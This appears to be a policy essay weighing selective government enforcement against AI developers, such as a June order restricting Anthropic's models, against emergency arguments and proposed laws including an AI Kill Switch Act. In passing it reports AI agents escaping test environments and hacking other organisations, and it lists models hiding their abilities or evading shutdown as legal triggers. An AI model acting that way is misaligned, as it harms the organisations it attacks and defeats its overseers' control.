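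Partisan differences over AI predate the Anthropic disputes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials supported government regulation of AI less than Democrats did in surveys from 2022 and 2023. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied several early state laws. It argues that legislators could cooperate at first because neither party had an established position on AI. Cooperation became harder as legislators connected AI to issues the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised and bills imposed stronger rules. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, so the argument rests more on the case studies. If this account is right, AI regulation would have become more partisan even without Trump's attacks on Anthropic, which at most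 sped up the change.

### What outlasts the original action

A selective action can lead to a lasting rule even if it fails. Trump's 2020 order against TikTok never took effect, but it started a debate that ended in a law backed by large majorities in both parties. The ban on Kaspersky's software likewise preceded a general supply-chain statute. Some observers expected the same after the June order. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that the order was rushed and legally dubious, but that it had made the industry want a more predictable process, which Anthropic had wanted all along. These successes are easier to remember than selective actions that led nowhere, so they don't show how often selective actions lead to lasting rules.

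A dispute with one company can also lead to a lasting general rule that safety advocates would dislike because it discourages precautions. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, a national security directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with any AI company that restricts how the government uses its technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

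Enforcement can also affect customers after it ends. Kahn reports that the June order, which officials lifted within three weeks, made businesses, particularly in Europe, doubt whether they could depend on American frontier models. Some began to consider models they could download and run themselves, the most capable of which were Chinese. A short shutdown meant to reduce danger may therefore have pushed some users towards models that nobody can withdraw.

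How long a restriction lasts depends on who can cancel it. If the other party has a one in eight chance each year of taking power and canceling it, the restriction would last eight years on average. If the president who imposed it also has an even chance each year of changing his mind, the average falls to about 1.8 years. These numbers are invented, but both TikTok and Anthropic got relief from the president whose administration had first acted against them, without waiting for an election.

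State laws avoid part of this problem because a president can't order a state's attorney general to stop enforcing them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Illinois legislature had passed an AI bill almost unanimously despite a threat from Trump. Both Republican and Democratic states had passed laws that year restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Congress could still override such laws, but Republican support in the states would make them harder to portray as one party's attack on a company.

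## How advocates can judge a particular action

Selective enforcement does most of its harm slowly. Party loyalties harden over months or years, and companies gradually learn to keep quiet. An advocate who thinks AI could soon kill a large part of humanity may reasonably ask why such harms should count against an action that stops a dangerous model today.

### The emergency argument

If a catastrophe is likely and time is short, an effective stop may be worth a great deal of damage to the legal system, because that damage, unlike extinction, can be repaired later. Governments also tend to write rules only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for a disaster may not work with an AI system more intelligent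 than people, because people might never recover from it.

Unfair action is also more tempting when there are few fair rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, often jokes that OpenAI and Anthropic face fewer rules than a San Francisco sandwich shop. Fortune (2026) repeats the joke but notes that California's law on frontier AI has made it less true. Still, an advocate who rejects every halt that is imposed unfairly may wait a long time for a fair one.

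A rough calculation shows how good a stop has to be. It is worth its costs if

*e* × *d* − *x* × *g* > *L* / *V*

Here *e* is the chance that the stop works, and *d* is how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe if it does. An unfair action may also reduce the chance of a good general safety law by *x*, and such a law would lower the probability of catastrophe by *g*. *L* is the legal and economic harm the action does, and *V* is the harm of a catastrophe.

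Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and the action does 50. To offset its own harm, the action has to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. Suppose also that a successful stop lowers it by 2 percentage points and a good law would lower it by 5.

| Chance that the stop works | Chance of a good law | Net fall in the probability of catastrophe | Worth it? |
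|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Stays at 30% | 2 points | Yes |
| 25% | Stays at 30% | 0.5 points | Breaks even |
| 25% | Falls to 25% | 0.25 points | No |
| 25% | Rises to 35% | 0.75 points | Yes |
| 5% | Falls to 25% | −0.15 points | No |

A stop that is certain to work would justify up to four times the legal damage assumed here, which explains much of the argument's appeal.

Higher stakes can strengthen or weaken the case for an enforcement action. If a catastrophe would do 10 million units of harm, lowering its probability by even a quarter of a percentage point far outweighs 50 units of direct damage. But an action that probably won't work and makes a good law less likely can raise the probability of catastrophe, and then higher stakes make the action worse. Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe has to care about trusted institutions, because people may need them to stop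 the next dangerous model.

This objection is weaker if time is very short. An advocate who expects a catastrophe within a year can treat *x* × *g* as nearly zero, since Congress probably won't pass a good law by then. But in that case the stop has to last most of that year, and the June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days.

Restricting access to a model is also probably not the kind of stop the argument needs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues, as Schneier did, that such restrictions provide only a short delay, and recommends using it to patch software and strengthen infrastructure. The administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the federal agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. A delay meant for strengthening defences is much less useful if the government imposing it is also weakening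 them.

People with different fears can use the same argument. An official who thinks losing an AI race to China would be a catastrophe could use the same inequality to justify forcing a developer to drop its safeguards. David Sacks has already objected that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune. Advocates who want to invoke an emergency therefore need a standard of evidence that they would also accept from their opponents.

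### What people said about the June order

Individuals welcomed the June order, but no safety organisation seems to have endorsed it outright. One commenter on philipreal's page on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, said the order had lowered their "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because officials had shown that they would withdraw a lucrative model at short notice. The commenter thought that if officials did this to other companies and other governments followed, developers would have much less reason to build more intelligent models.

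After reading a reply suggesting that the order was retaliation, the same commenter added that the order would instead raise their estimate of the danger if officials didn't treat OpenAI's next models the same way. For this person, selectivity determined whether the order reduced the danger at all. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which met part of the commenter's test. The commenter also thought that vetting users would do little about the risk of an AI system escaping human control, since powerful models would still be in use.

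Before the June order, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy models that matter to national security. But it called the White House's earlier intervention over access to Mythos "extremely sub-optimal" because officials had neither a specific legal power nor a threshold for using it. After the order, Transformer called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. This criticism is more credible because Transformer had already applied the same standard to a milder intervention.

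AI Village, a group that has run public events to test the safeguards of AI models, helped draft the security leaders' letter against the order. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies, but argues that this attempt did far more harm than good. The Center for American Progress is more sympathetic to the order, granting that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it distrusts this administration, whose record of pursuing its enemies leaves "little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt".

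Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, called the order "a very good version of a very bad thing" in a comment that Zvi quotes. He was pleased that officials had chosen a way to restrict access that was so badly designed he expected it to fail. Anyone who wants governments to be able to restrict models should find that prediction discouraging, because the failure could discredit a better attempt.

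### Six questions to ask

Nobody can measure *e*, *d* or *x* for a real enforcement action. Six more practical questions help in estimating them.

*Is there checkable evidence of danger?* Someone other than the officials and the company should be able to examine the evidence, though it needn't be public. It should also concern the danger officials are citing. Transformer reports that in June one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Sacks wrote that Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak. Those are different dangers that need different evidence, and when the restriction would end depends on which one justifies it.

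*Would comparable companies get the same treatment?* Advocates can ask whether officials would still sign the order if it named a rival, and which models would pass the standard. AI Village points out that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks. If every model fails, officials must be choosing their target for some other reason.

Advocates can ask whether the legal power fits the purpose. Congress designs the limits on a power for a particular problem, so those limits may not work when officials use the power for something else. Sherman (2026) also points out, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Advocates can also look at what else officials are doing. Dean Ball, whom Zvi quotes, was baffled that an administration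 in favour of exporting advanced AI chips to China would keep Britons from using Fable.

*Did the government give reasons, and can the company appeal?* In an emergency, the government can give its reasons a few days after it acts. The appeal has to be quick enough that the company can win before the restriction has done most of its damage.

The question of *who gains* deserves less weight than the others, because a rival or a hostile official can be right. It mainly helps advocates decide how closely to check the evidence. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Advocates should want very good evidence before supporting such a delay.

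*Can the action become a general rule?* An advocate can check by trying to write the rule in one sentence without naming the company. For example, a rule could require a developer to withdraw a model if independent testers show that it can help users carry out serious attacks that other available models can't help with. Nobody would propose a rule requiring a developer to withdraw a model because an investor has spoken to the Treasury Secretary.

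### The questions applied to five cases

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Since August, the European Union's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $1.4 billion at its May rate of revenue. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests.

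| Question | June order | Pentagon designations | OpenAI restructuring | Grok investigations | Planned EU investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable evidence? | Some, but officials published none | Two courts disagreed | Yes, OpenAI announced its plan | Yes, anyone could see the images | Yes, from the companies themselves |
| Same treatment for comparable companies? | In part: officials restricted GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5 | Doubtful, since rivals' models also refuse requests | No close comparator | Mostly | In part: Meta disclosed a similar incident |
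| Power fits the purpose? | Poorly | Arguably for the Pentagon's own purchases, not for the boycott | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Reasons and an appeal? | Few reasons, no quick appeal | Written reasons after the announcement, then two courts | Published terms, with courts available | Varies by country | Yes, on paper |
| Who gains? | Sellers of comparable models, briefly | OpenAI, and officials who wanted fewer limits | Mainly the non-profit | Mainly the people in the pictures | Organisations at risk of such hacks, perhaps European rivals |
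| Possible general rule? | Yes, with a published threshold | Yes, but a harmful one | Yes, for charities | Yes | Yes, if the Commission explains what containment it expects |

Advocates shouldn't just count the good answers, because flawless procedure can't justify stopping a model that isn't dangerous, and strong evidence of danger can justify a short stop even if the procedure is poor. The Pentagon case also shows why they should consider what the action would require as a general rule. Officials could easily forbid every developer from setting limits on military use, but the military would then have fewer safeguards.

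The OpenAI and Grok cases do well on these questions partly because officials used laws written for roughly the problem they faced. The dangers were also smaller than those from a model that can attack computer networks. Old laws fit familiar harms best, so an advocate who supported only actions that do well on every question would tend to support action on lesser risks and miss the worst ones.

Some answers about the June order depend on whom the reader trusts. Someone who believes the government's unpublished tests could answer the evidence question with a clear yes. Trust doesn't affect the answers about legal fit and appeal, because Lutnick used a restriction on foreigners to withdraw the model from everyone, and Anthropic could get it reinstated only by satisfying the officials who had withdrawn it.

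In the European case, the comparison with Meta is awkward for the Commission. It may have good reasons to leave Meta out, such as a less serious breach, but it should give them. It could also treat companies that reported promptly more leniently, to avoid discouraging disclosure.

### Supporting a restriction and contesting the process

An advocate who finds good evidence of danger but a bad procedure can support the restriction and object to the procedure. In June, they could have supported keeping Fable 5 offline for a week while independent testers repeated Amazon's work. At the same time, they could have asked officials to test GPT-5.5 in the same way, publish their reasons by the end of the week, and immediately restore access to Mythos 5 for vetted organisations that nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

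Anthropic took a somewhat similar position, although it disputed the danger. The company complied with the order, having little choice as its target, but objected to it in a statement on 12 June. It also repeated there that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts".

Officials can quote the first part of a two-part position and ignore the second. An advocate can make this harder by setting a date when the support lapses if the reasons haven't appeared. People may still find the position hard to follow. *Anthropic Against Itself*, a pre-2026 essay by Leicht about the company's political strategy, argues that a developer can't easily be both a neutral source of warnings and a political fighter, because opponents discount its warnings. Safety groups have much the same problem. If they cheer whenever officials hurt a company they dislike,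 fewer people will believe them when they warn about the next model. They can help protect their credibility by criticising a bad process even when it produces a welcome result.

A court can also find fault with how an agency imposed a restriction and still leave the restriction in force. Courts normally cancel a federal agency's decision if the agency hasn't explained it properly. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), however, the D.C. Circuit weighed how serious the fault was against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause, and it sent a badly explained rule on fees back to the agency while leaving it in force. An advocate who files a brief in a case about a dangerous model could ask for the same remedy, so that the company can win on procedure without putting the model straight back on sale. This would have been difficult in June, because Congress has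 exempted export controls from most of the usual review.

### Laws that would allow an emergency block

People who want much stricter measures than the June order also have legal reasons to go through Congress. Aaron Scher, who wrote *Governing AI R&D* with Mark, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Mark and Scher accept that a president's emergency powers might cover dangerous AI in a true emergency. But they think agencies need a new statute to run a lasting system of approvals, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise any power of great economic or political importance. They also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI.

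Two days before the order, Amodei suggested a system of this kind, modelled on the FAA. Outside evaluators would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The framework Anthropic published with his essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if their developers had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated breaches. In the full version, Anthropic asks for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion.

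The draft bill that Politico published in October was weaker in at least two ways. In June, Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. The June framework would have let Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, but the draft would override several state laws anyway. The June order may have made Anthropic more wary of government, but it doesn't obviously explain why the company would want less supervision of evaluators.

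Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests a better way to handle emergencies. The FAA can suspend an airline's or aircraft maker's certificate immediately if it finds that safety requires it. The company then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole case within 60. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had a ruling on the emergency by 19 June, eleven days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Officials could still have acted first, as Zvi wants, but they would have had to justify the emergency to another agency within a week.

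The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test. The bill would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. It covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The shutdown requirement would be hard to use selectively, because every covered company would have the same duty before anything went wrong.

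The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. FindLaw lists several triggers, including ten deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model that hides its abilities or evades attempts to shut it down. Officials can't easily fabricate ten deaths to punish a company they dislike, but the death and damage thresholds are useless against a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as the jailbreak in June. Hidden abilities are a better early warning, but they are also much easier to allege, so a hostile official would find that trigger the easiest to abuse.

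The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) says the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. That might improve the technical judgment, but it would do little to stop a president from acting on a grudge, because all three officials work for him. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic was earning nearly $130 million a day by May, so a large developer might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off its main product. Some of the bill's backers don't want to slow AI at all. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office called it a braking system "that lets American AI accelerate".

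The Center for American Progress describes the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to deal with some of the problems. The FRONTIER Act puts a civilian agency in charge, which would help because the Pentagon buys from AI companies and has its own disputes with them. But the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, is also a civilian agency. Advocates comparing versions of the bill should pay more attention to how soon officials must give reasons and who hears the appeal than to which agency is in charge.

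Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to philipreal's page. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The ban would apply to everyone, but its definition of superintelligence could still allow selective enforcement. A system would qualify if it matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so prosecutors could argue that several companies already sell one and then choose which company to charge.

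Sacks's main practical objection to a regulator is that models would wait in long queues for approval. This applies to testing before release, and Congress could address it by setting a deadline after which a developer may release its model unless officials have given a reason to stop it. The objection barely applies to a power to withdraw a model in an emergency, because that power doesn't require developers to get approval before release.

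None of these safeguards would help if officials could avoid them by using an older law, for example by sending another export-control letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and access to the courts to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used".
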